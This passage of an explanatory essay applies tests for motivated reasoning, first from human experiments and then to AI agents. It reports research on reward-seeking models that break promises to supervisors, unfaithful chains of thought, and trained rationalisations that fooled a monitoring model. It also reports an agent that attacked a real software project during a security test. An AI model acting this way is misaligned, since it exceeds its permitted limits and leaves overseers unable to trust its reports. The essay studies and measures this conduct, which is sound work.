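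A year later he published his hypotheses and then repeated the experiment with 982 people who preferred one of the parties. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording but only 3.5 points on other political questions. The results for crime under Obama, maths ability and the media were not individually significant. The general effect therefore looks sound, but its size depends a lot on the question.

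The design has also helped to show that good news does not always create a motive. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler found that the wish to think well of the world had a negligible effect when politics was not involved. People seem to defend beliefs that matter to their identity more readily than beliefs that are merely pleasant.

### What if the guess is not a true median?

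Thaler's calculation depends on the first guess being the participant's real median. Many people do not know what a median is and may give their mean instead. The two differ only when someone's beliefs are lopsided, for example if she thinks the rate is probably about 50 but might be 200. In about a third of cases, the guess was exactly halfway between the lower and upper bounds the participant had given, which suggests that her beliefs were symmetrical. The effect was about as large in those cases.

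Participants could also have cheated. Someone certain that the answer lies between 0 and 20 can guess 20, knowing that any message saying "greater" must be false. She loses some points on the guess but gains more on judging the message. In the first round, however, participants did not yet know that a message was coming, and their scores on both tasks were about the same as in later rounds.

An unmotivated error in one direction is harder to rule out. Suppose that the Republican says 56 but, if she thought about it properly, would give the truth a 54.5 per cent chance of being higher. She should then put the probability of True News at 54.5 per cent after reading "greater" and 45.5 per cent after reading "less". That 9-point gap is as large as the one Thaler found, and it would arise without any motive. It would appear in the averages if people's first guesses tended to be slightly less favourable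 to their party than their considered opinions.

This might happen if people guess quickly, then think again when they see the second screen. Thaler replies that they spent about as long on unwelcome messages (14.8 seconds) as on welcome ones (14.6). That shows they did not spend longer on welcome messages, but the gap would also appear if people thought again after every message and moved towards their party's view each time. Thaler concedes that this explanation overlaps with his own, since the motive may make second thoughts more partisan. A researcher could test the explanation by giving people time to reconsider their guesses before any message appears.

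Some participants may have misunderstood what "Fake News" meant. A Bayesian who thought it sent true and false messages at random would still learn nothing. Participants who thought it was biased against their own party would have had reason to trust welcome messages more, but they should then also have revised their guesses more after a welcome message than after an unwelcome one they trusted equally. *The Fake News Effect* reports no significant sign of this, though the data are not precise enough to rule it out for everyone.

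The revised guesses also make it less likely that people were only expressing support for their side. Someone who wanted to make a political statement could have made it with her first guess and would have had no reason to move further in the same direction.

An investigator could use the design on the founder by asking about test results that she has not seen but the investigator has. She would state her median for the number of failures in each test, and a coin toss would decide whether the message about it was true. As with the paired reports, the investigator would need many such questions, about her own products and her competitors'. The investigator would also need to check that her guesses are sincere. If she names a higher number of failures than she really expects in order to seem responsible, she will honestly believe a message that says "fewer", and the investigator will mistake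 this for wishful thinking.

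## Changing the motive to see whether it is the cause

Even if the founder consistently favours good news about her own heaters, her wish to launch may not be the reason. She designed the heaters and has worked with them for years, so she differs from a competitor's employee in much more than what she wants. The most direct way to find out whether a wish affects people's judgement is to randomly assign people to a group that is given the wish or a group that isn't. Large enough groups will start with much the same beliefs on average. If everyone then sees the same evidence, any clear difference between the groups' conclusions must come from something the assignment changed.

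An experimenter can change people's motives in several ways:

- Assign a role, for example by asking half the participants to argue that a heater is safe and half to argue that it is dangerous.
- Pay for one conclusion, for example by promising a bonus if the heater turns out to be safe.
- Pay for accuracy, which leaves the wish in place but gives people more reason to get the answer right.
- Remove the benefit, so that people no longer gain anything from the conclusion they would have preferred.

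### Plaintiffs and defendants with the same file

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, describes an experiment based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The experimenters randomly assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant within each pair of participants, and gave both the same 27 pages about the case. The participants predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, then tried to agree on a settlement.

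The judge had already ruled, so a high prediction could not raise the award, and participants earned a reward for predicting it closely. In this group's experiments with the case, plaintiffs still predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, on average.

In the 1995 experiment, some participants learned their roles before reading the file, and others learned them afterwards. Everyone had a role and had read the same pages before making predictions. The two sides disagreed more, and failed to settle more often, when they had known their roles while reading. The timing would not have mattered if people had simply named whatever figure suited their side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from how people evaluate the information.

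The experiment had only 94 participants, but Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it with results largely in line with the original. The effect was probably smaller, though. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing one's role first widened the disagreement about the judge's award by 0.39 standard deviations in the replication, compared with 0.93 in the original. (A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary.)

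Little and Nunnari found a similar effect of timing when they assigned people to argue about ballot propositions. They also asked participants for their views after each piece of information. As they read, people who knew they would have to argue in favour became more favourable than others who saw the same mixture of information. This shift accounted for about half of the timing effect, although Little and Nunnari had not planned the analysis in advance.

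Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the lawsuit again to look for a remedy. They asked about half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $4,676 among students who had listed weaknesses and $21,783 among the others. Of the pairs who had listed weaknesses, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

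All the students still gained by winning, so the exercise seems to have worked by making them consider evidence they would otherwise have neglected. However, the instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. Some students may have adjusted their predictions for that reason alone, although Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking the founder for the best reasons to think her heater dangerous would therefore probably do more good than warning her about motivated reasoning.

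### Debaters on assigned sides

Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same bias outside the laboratory, among 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned teams to support or oppose each motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare, without any research. Just before the debate, the debaters judged how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For the motion that the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable, the statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people interviewed in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, did the United Kingdom more harm than good.

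Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same on average. After they had prepared, those supporting a motion thought the facts that favoured it were about 7 percentage points more likely than those opposing it did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms. Hearing both sides for an hour reduced the gap in factual beliefs only to about 5 points, and most of that remained the next day. But the debaters' assigned side made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities before the debate.

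At the two online competitions, adjudicators answered the same factual questions without a side to defend. Their average answer fell between the averages of the two groups of debaters, which suggests that both groups' beliefs had shifted. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but were just as biased in their confidence that their side would win.

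The debaters had no common file to read, so the evidence was less firmly fixed than in the lawsuit. After preparing, they reported that 57 per cent of the arguments they could think of supported their own side. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes thinking of reasons for a motion may reasonably find some of them persuasive. But she also knows she looked harder for those reasons because she was assigned that side by chance, and she should allow for this. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debaters failed to do so.

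### Changing only the motive

Even a randomly assigned treatment may change more than a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this objection to two common designs, in which researchers vary either a study's conclusion or the party that endorses a policy. A Democrat who hears that her party supports a policy may want to like it for that reason, but she may also have learned something about the policy, because she trusts her party's judgement.

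Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that earlier researchers had not changed partisan motives cleanly because they used political information to do it. He designed an experiment for more than 2,000 Americans that used personal feedback instead. About a week after a first survey, some were told that they had done well or badly on it, and others that their answers were similar to or different from most people's. Merola assigned this feedback at random, and for most of them it was untrue. He wanted to satisfy or threaten people's wish to think well of themselves, or their wish to belong, before they learned about unemployment and the budget deficit under different presidents.

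Merola's summary gives the design but no results. His feedback probably isolates motive better than a party endorsement does, but it could still act as evidence. Someone who hears that she did badly has reason to trust her own judgement less and follow new information more, even if her pride is unaffected. She also has reason to doubt her answers if she hears that most people disagreed with her.

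The lawsuit avoids this problem, because being randomly assigned to play the plaintiff gives a participant no information about the accident. But besides making her want to win, the role requires her to prepare for a negotiation, and thinking about what to say could slant her view of the case even if she did not care who won.

Giving people a financial stake in one conclusion comes closer to changing only what they want to believe. In experiments by Coutts and Barron, people's payments depended on dice or coloured balls, but this did not make them give extra weight to good news. But in work by Uri Gneezy and colleagues, cited by Little and Nunnari, advisers could earn a commission for recommending one of two investments, and the commission affected their views more if they learned of it before reviewing the investments. Perhaps money has more influence when people have someone to persuade,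 or when the evidence leaves more room for interpretation.

### Mistakes that depend on who benefits

In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2019) removed the benefit of a conclusion by changing who would receive the money. In their simplest experiment, people chose between a payment to themselves and a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The donation was shown as a sum, such as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents. In other choices, the sum ended with "+ 0", which did not change the total.

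People were still less likely to choose the donation when the list included the extra zero. To test whether selfishness was the cause, Exley and Kessler gave another group the same lists but replaced the payment to the participant with $1.50 for the same charity. They kept the stakes comparable by first measuring how much money each person in the selfish group valued as highly as a $1.50 donation, then offering her that amount.

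| | Own money against charity | Charity against charity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra zero on choosing the list | −6 percentage points | +1 point (not significant) |
| Chose a list but rejected it with the extra zero, at least once | 50% of people | 26% of people |
| Did this at least twice, with different totals | 29% of people | 14% of people |

Lack of ability cannot explain the difference. When Exley and Kessler paid another group to add up the lists, that group got at least 98 per cent right, with or without the extra zero. In the selfish version, showing people the total reduced the effect, but the effect disappeared only when they also had to type in the total before choosing. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced all the published results from the paper's data and code, but some missing data about individual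 participants limited their further checks.

So a motive can produce what looks like an ordinary mistake. But the mistake was in what people chose, and they probably did not believe that adding a zero made the donation smaller. Exley and Kessler think people used the zero as an excuse. Similarly, if the founder misreads "not significant" only in reports she dislikes, she may know what the phrase means.

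Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tried to remove the benefit while still measuring beliefs. According to Little and Nunnari, they gave people information either as fact or as a hypothetical, reasoning that people gain less by resisting a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less in response to the real information, particularly when it was unfavourable. However, this may be partly because they doubted that the real information was true, which there is less point in doing with a hypothetical.

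### When people do not mean what they say

Survey respondents may give answers that make their party look good without believing them, as some Republicans may have done when pollsters asked about the 2020 election. If this explained all the differences between the parties' answers, those differences would not be evidence of motivated reasoning, because nobody's beliefs would have been affected.

In 2015, John Bullock and three colleagues tested this by paying people for correct answers to factual questions about politics. They also paid some people for admitting they did not know, so that those with no idea had less reason to guess in their party's favour. Small payments greatly reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna studied why supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than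 its opponents. That gap also shrank when the researchers gave people a reason to be accurate.

These results show that unpaid answers can exaggerate how far the parties disagree about facts, but it is harder to tell what people believed. In an invented example, the parties' answers differ by 20 points without payment and by 8 points with it. Some of the 12-point drop may come from people who gave insincere answers when they weren't paid. But some people may have meant their first answers and changed their minds when the money made them think harder. Others may have given the answer they expected the researchers to count as correct, as someone who thinks the government falsifies unemployment figures could do by giving the official one.

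The remaining 8 points are also ambiguous. They could come from motivated reasoning, from honest differences in what people have heard, or from people who would rather support their party than earn a small payment.

If payment makes no difference, that does not prove that people are sincere either. Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accuracy at the online competitions and found no clear sign that debaters' factual beliefs were less biased when it was €50 than when it was €5. But their scoring rule hardly penalised small exaggerations. If a debater believes that the probability of a statement is *p* but reports *q*, then

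loss in her chance of winning the prize = (*q* − *p*)²

The comparison between the prizes is better evidence against large exaggerations than against small ones, because small exaggerations reduce expected winnings very little and the comparison was imprecise, with a standard error of about 3 points. With a €50 prize, someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.8 gives up a 4 per cent chance of winning, worth €2. The whole 7-point gap would appear if every debater shifted her answer 3.5 points towards her own side. Each would give up only about a 0.12 per cent chance, worth 6 cents, and only if the researchers' random draw picked that answer for payment.

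Varying when people learned their roles in the lawsuit gives stronger evidence that they meant what they said, because they all had the same reason to exaggerate when they answered. If an investigator asks the founder to bet on the next test, the bet has to be large compared with what she gains by seeming confident. A €20 bet would not outweigh an investor's good opinion.

### From a group to one person

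An experiment can show that a motive affected a group without showing which members it affected. The 7-point gap between debaters on opposing sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If their answers roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen supporter of a motion would have a more favourable belief than a randomly chosen opponent about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two sides did not differ. Knowing someone's side therefore tells us very little about why she gave a particular answer.

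The same problem appears in Exley and Kessler's figures, where the mistake is visible. Of every 100 people who could keep the money, 50 rejected a donation at least once because of the zero, but so did 26 of every 100 people who had nothing to gain. If the motive never prevented anyone from making the mistake, it caused about 24 of the 50 cases. So when someone makes this mistake and benefits from it, it is about as likely as not that she would have made it anyway. People who made it twice are hardly easier to diagnose, since the same calculation gives 15 out of 29.

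An investigator cannot randomly assign the founder a wish to launch, but might be able to remove part of that wish. Her investors could, for example, promise to pay her the same whether or not the launch goes ahead. If she soon becomes more worried about the heater without learning anything new, that is some evidence that money had been affecting her judgement. If she doesn't change her mind, the investigator learns less, because the founder may still want to see herself as a careful engineer or to stand by what she has already said.

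The investigator can combine this with three checks:

1. Reverse the result. Give her matched reports on her own and competitors' products, with the results reversed, and calculate her bias score.
2. Fix the standard in advance. Before the laboratory tests ten more units, ask her to write down how many failures would stop the launch, and which flaws in the method would make her reject the result whether it was good or bad.
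3. Ask a disinterested judge. Give a safety engineer from another company the autumn report with the results removed, along with the founder's objections, and ask how much each objection should count. The same engineer should review any objection that she adds after seeing the new results.

Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a wish is responsible for the founder's belief. Suppose also that 60 per cent of people in the founder's position would fail all three checks if a wish were responsible, but only 15 per cent if it were not. If the founder fails all three, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 0.8.

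None of the experiments described here measured those two percentages, so the result is no more reliable than the guesses used for them. The investigator should also estimate the chance of failing all three checks together, as in this example, rather than multiply three separate ratios, because a single cause, such as a long-standing distrust of the laboratory, could make her fail more than one check.

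A probability of 0.8 would be a good reason to let someone else decide whether the heater is safe to sell. It would not justify telling her colleagues that she had deceived herself, because one in five people with the same results would have reached their belief without wishful thinking.

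## Applying the tests to language models

Suppose the founder had given the laboratory's data to an AI agent and asked it for the safety report she needs before the launch. The agent combines a language model, a program that has learned from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next, with tools for opening files and running code. Developers usually train such a model further by rewarding some of its outputs, for example those that complete a task. If the agent reports that the heater is safe, an investigator may wonder whether it accepted weak evidence because that conclusion let it finish the job. The same question arises in the UK AI Security Institute's study of an agent that mistook real targets for simulated ones.

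An agent is in some ways easier to test than the founder. An investigator can run it hundreds of times from the same starting point, changing one word of the data each time, and it will have no memory of earlier runs. The results are harder to interpret, because people disagree about whether a model believes or wants anything.

### What could stand in for evidence, belief and motive

A model's evidence in a run includes its instructions, the files it opened and the output of the commands it ran. Logs can record all of this, but nobody can list everything the model learned in training.

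An investigator can estimate a model's beliefs by asking it for probabilities or having it choose between claims. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) asked each of four agents 162 times per topic which of two claims was more likely, and ranked the claims by how often the agent chose them. Investigators can reasonably treat such answers as beliefs if they also predict what the agent does.

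Motives are harder to attribute to language models. On a functional view, which defines a motive by what it does, a trained tendency towards an outcome counts as a motive if it biases how the model seeks, weighs or accepts evidence. Mele's account of self-deception already allows a wish to bias people without their intending or noticing it. The functional view goes further and does not require the wish to feel like anything.

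Even on this view, a bias alone is not enough for motivated reasoning. A kitchen scale that always reads 10 grams low is biased, but it has no tendency towards any outcome. An agent trained to finish reports might accept weak evidence that a heater passed or failed a safety test, depending on which result would let it finish. An agent that calls every heater safe, whatever the task, is more like the scale.

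Critics can object that a model has no wants, so calling its biased output "motivated" wrongly implies that it cares about something. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a want. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its complex behavior. Even by this generous standard, a model might represent the world but lack desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents built from language models have beliefs and desires on many accounts of what these are. But it accepts that psychofunctionalists, who consider how a mind works inside as well as what it does, may exclude systems so unlike us.

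We can make most of the measurements without settling this dispute:

| Measurement | What we have to assume about the model |
|---|---|
| Comparing its ratings of matched reports with opposite results | Nothing about its mind, since the score only compares outputs |
| Comparing its change of probability with Bayes' rule | Its stated probabilities work like beliefs |
| Testing whether a trained tendency changes how it treats evidence, and calling the result motivated reasoning | The functional view of motives |
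| Diagnosing self-deception as Davidson described it | It has real beliefs and wants, and is aware that the evidence points the other way |

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured something like a motive without assuming that models have feelings. They tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and company leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

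The models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Late in that run, the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

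This is good evidence of a tendency to do what the grader rewards. It is not yet evidence of motivated reasoning, because a model can break a promise without misjudging any evidence, just as the salesman could sell the heater without believing it was safe. In Kahan's terms, Højmark and colleagues identified a goal, but an investigator would still have to show that the goal affected how the model reasoned.

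### Missing knowledge, inconsistency and agreeing with the user

If the agent calls the heater safe, it may just be missing a fact, such as that the laboratory's sensors stop recording above a certain temperature. The investigator can add that fact to the agent's instructions and run it again.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may call the heater safe in one run and dangerous in the next. Repeating each version many times shows how much the answers vary by chance. Small changes of wording can also shift the answers, so the investigator should try several wordings and check whether the difference between versions consistently favours the same outcome.

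A third possibility is that the agent is agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several systems in conversations where the user had revealed a position on abortion. When the user then asked about gun control, only Grok's answers depended on that position. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.1 for strongly pro-life users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for other groups of users.

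To detect this in the heater case, the investigator can have the agent record its judgment before it hears the founder's opinion. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which an agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before reading the user's next message. If the agent wrote that the heater was probably dangerous but changed its mind after the founder complained, without any new evidence, her complaint is the likely cause.

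On the functional view, a trained tendency to win the user's approval could be a motive, so the investigator should say which goal she suspects. To test for approval-seeking, she could vary what the founder hopes for while keeping the task the same. She could then test for a goal of finishing the task by varying which conclusion finishes it while the founder expresses no preference.

Even a consistent asymmetry may not come from a motive. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk and then revised the estimate in light of new evidence. They revised it more for bad news than for equally strong good news, by about 5 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 20 when it was strong. The models had no obvious motive to give bad news more weight, and may have learned a doctor's caution from their training text. *In-context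 learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found an optimism bias, but only when the prompt implied agency, and simulations suggested that the asymmetry was rational in those tasks.

### An accurate chain of thought can still be motivated

Many models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It may not be faithful, so an investigator can't count on finding the motive there.

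Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, point out that whether a chain of thought is faithful and whether it is motivated are separate questions. The heater agent could produce any of these combinations:

| | The process is even-handed | The process favours one conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **The text is faithful** | It checks the sample size in both reports and writes that it did | It rejects the bad report because ten units seem too few, and writes exactly that, but would not have raised the objection to a good report |
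| **The text is unfaithful** | It works out a percentage by a shortcut but writes out the method taught in schools | It accepts a pass because that finishes the task, but writes that the laboratory has an excellent reputation |

The text in the top right cell contains no lies, so the investigator would find the problem only by giving the agent a matching report with the opposite result.

### The same data under different labels

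A model may also treat two sets of results differently because it had different expectations about them. Yang tested this by giving agents identical numbers with different labels. In the medical task, an agent analysed 20,000 invented health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or just "X", depending on the run. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol the most likely cause of the three and vaccination the least likely.

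In these records the exposure really did cause cancer, and an agent could find this by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. If it also adjusted for later doctor's visits and medication, the harm looked smaller than it was. Yang then made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. These are the percentages of runs in which each agent's preferred analysis contained the mistake:

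| | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 72 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent might honestly think that vaccine records call for a different analysis from alcohol records, but then its treatment of them should differ in the same way in both sets. Gemini and GLM instead made the mistake more often for the vaccine when the mistake hid a harm, and more often for alcohol when it invented one. The pattern is weaker for Gemini, whose 8 per cent is only four runs out of 50. Claude's difference disappeared in the second set but did not reverse.

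Missing guidance explains part of the result. When the vaccine really was harmful, GLM originally detected the harm in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for alcohol. The figure for the vaccine rose to 28 per cent when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 46 per cent when he also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, still 54 points below the figure for alcohol.

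Yang calls his evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", and it can also be interpreted another way. A strong prior belief that vaccines don't cause throat cancer would justify checking the analysis more carefully. But an agent that keeps adjusting the analysis until the estimated harm shrinks, and then reports the result as what the data show, counts its prior twice, like the engineer who discounted the inspector's statement. Kahan would call this confirmation bias, while Yang calls it motivated reasoning because he treats protecting a prior belief as a directional goal. The task gave the agents no other stake in the answer.

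### Models with and without personas

Another approach is to give models the experiments that psychologists gave people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models from five families. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation later moved closer to their party's position on the law. Expecting to justify their opinion of the law itself made no difference.

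Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions without assigning them a persona. They measured whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support for a policy did the same to the models' support. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if people and a model rank the conditions in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Only three models answered often enough to be compared with people in all four studies. Their average correlations were 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.17 for o3-mini. A correlation of 0.24 means that, ignoring ties, the model's answers matched the human participants' on which of two conditions produced more support about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, so Pate and colleagues conclude that models without personas do not reproduce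 human motivated reasoning.

That conclusion is fair, but we can infer little from it about whether models have motives of their own. The prompt about party affiliation works on people who already belong to a party. A model without a persona has no party to defend, so we should expect the prompt to have little effect, even if training had given the model a strong tendency to finish tasks. The missing answers also matter, because models declined to answer more often in some conditions than in others.

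The study also gives a reason to be careful with models' stated opinions. In the two studies that asked for ratings of the arguments, people's average opinion of a policy correlated strongly (0.79 and 0.90) with how much stronger they found the arguments for it than those against it. The models' correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. If a model's opinion is only loosely related to its view of the arguments, it is less clear that the opinion works like a belief.

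Models given personas have produced more human-like results. In 2025, Saloni Dash and three colleagues reported human-like motivated reasoning in models assigned traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents with different personas analyse an immigration dataset that 42 teams of researchers had already studied. The agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between the estimates of researchers with different ideologies. But when Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic profiles in one of the four studies, the models still did not match people.

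A persona may only tell the model whose behaviour to imitate, without giving it that person's motives. The text the model learned from includes a great deal of partisan argument, and a model playing a partisan can reproduce the bias in that argument. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that a model's scores on reasoning tasks were 33 per cent lower on average when it played a physically disabled person than when it played an able-bodied one. Being disabled gives nobody a motive to get a reasoning problem wrong, so the model was presumably following a stereotype.

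A model that writes a slanted answer may also be following instructions. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions as a judge, as a lawyer for one side or in no role. They scored each summary by subtracting the share of unfavourable facts it included from the share of favourable ones. In criminal cases, summaries written as a defence attorney favoured the defendant by 1 or 4 percentage points, depending on which model did the scoring. Those written as a prosecutor favoured the defendant by 0 or 2 points, and those written in no role by about 5. The role therefore had little effect, and the defence attorney summaries were no more favourable to the defendant than those written in no role. The instructions also told the defence attorney to present arguments for the client and rebut the other side, so a model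 that simply followed them would write a slanted summary.

On the functional view, a persona could still give a model a motive for as long as the instruction lasts. An investigator who wants to know about the model itself should look for a bias that remains when the model has no assigned persona.

### Training a model towards a forbidden answer

Howe and Carroll changed a model's tendencies through training, much as experimenters gave people a motive by assigning them to play plaintiff or defendant. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small model. One learned to comply with harmful requests, and the other four learned to recommend risky choices, safe choices, immediate rewards and delayed rewards, respectively. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and the training made the highest-scoring response more likely and the lowest-scoring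 one less likely.

They then tested each version on new questions, with instructions listing principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to justify their answers. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to social change. The versions trained towards risky and safe choices argued for opposite answers to the same kind of question, so the questions alone cannot explain the bias.

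Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the model's scores, one of them also scored 50 examples. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point of each other in 46. In one case, they were 1 and 5. When Howe and Carroll grouped scores of 1 and 2 as genuine and the rest as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

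This is good agreement, but all 50 examples came from one version of the model late in its training, and the human rater was not independent of the study. Agreement also shows only that the judge and the human rater responded to the same thing in the text. Howe and Carroll had told the judge to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, which a small model may produce whichever answer it argues for. One could test whether the judge was reacting to style by giving it equally clumsy reasoning that ends in the answer the principles require. If those examples also scored 4 or 5, the scores would be measuring bad writing.

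The order of the instructions is another problem. For the four versions trained on choices, the main prompt asked the model for its own answer before it worked through the principles, so the model may have been defending an answer it had already given rather than reasoning its way to one. Howe and Carroll reply that the model had seen the principles before it began to write. They also tried telling the models to apply the principles directly. The models then obeyed more often, but in most settings their obedience still fell with training, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to say how much of the unevenness was chance.

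A researcher could check whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by replacing the reasoning with a fair assessment and letting the model continue from there. If the model still gave the forbidden answer, its training would have fixed the answer in advance, and the written argument would be a rationalisation with no influence on it. Such arguments can mislead a reader whether or not they affect the answer. Howe and Carroll found that they sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged.

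### Predicting the answer from inside the model

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared a model's answers to the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, rather than relying on a judge's impression. They gave three small models questions on algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. In some hints, an expert favoured an option. Others presented the option as the model's own earlier answer, or marked it as correct in a label that looked hidden.

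A response counted as "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept a different answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Hints presented as the model's own earlier answer caused the most switches, and labels caused the fewest. Models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then tried to predict the switches from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small program that learns to predict a label from these numbers, and used only responses whose chain of thought did not mention the hint. They measured how often the probe scored a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of another kind. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

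Probes that used activations from before the model had written anything scored between 65 and 82 per cent. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned responses, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes that used activations from the end of the chain of thought did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for one of the three models.

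Another probe predicted which option the hint favoured. In one test with an expert's hint, its accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the chain of thought, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance in the middle, and 95 per cent near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer, without mentioning it. However, a probe could often identify the hinted option even when the model did not choose it, so finding the hint in the activations does not show that the model followed it.

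The label "motivated" covers too much. Suppose that a model gives option A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each. An expert recommends B. She is right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, so she is seven times as likely to recommend B if it is correct as if any other given option is. By Bayes' rule, B's probability should rise to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

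The model ought to switch from A to B, but Mirtaheri and Belkin would count the switch as motivated. They hinted at every option of every question in turn, so the "expert" was right no more often than chance, but a model that saw only one prompt could not know this. Leaving the expert out of the chain of thought would still be a fault, but the fault would be unfaithfulness, since following good advice without mentioning it is not motivated reasoning.

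The early probes may also have detected uncertainty. A model that is unsure of its answer has more reason to take advice, and is more likely to switch for any reason. This would fit the larger number of switches on common-sense questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they do not yet know which features their probes rely on. It would help to compare only questions on which the model was equally confident before it saw the hint.

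An experimenter could rule out reasonable deference by telling the model how reliable the hints are. If hints on a four-option question are right one time in four and otherwise point to a wrong option at random, they carry no information, like the messages in Thaler's experiment. A model that still switched its answer would be making a mistake, though perhaps only because it tends to repeat the option it has just read. To show a motive, the experimenter would need to make one option lead to an outcome that the model's training had favoured, such as finishing the task sooner, and find that worthless hints towards that option caused more switches than hints towards the others.

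## A worked diagnosis: an AI agent that took real targets for simulated ones

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, rejected the attempt. The Institute disclosed the incident in August and found that it caused no real-world harm.

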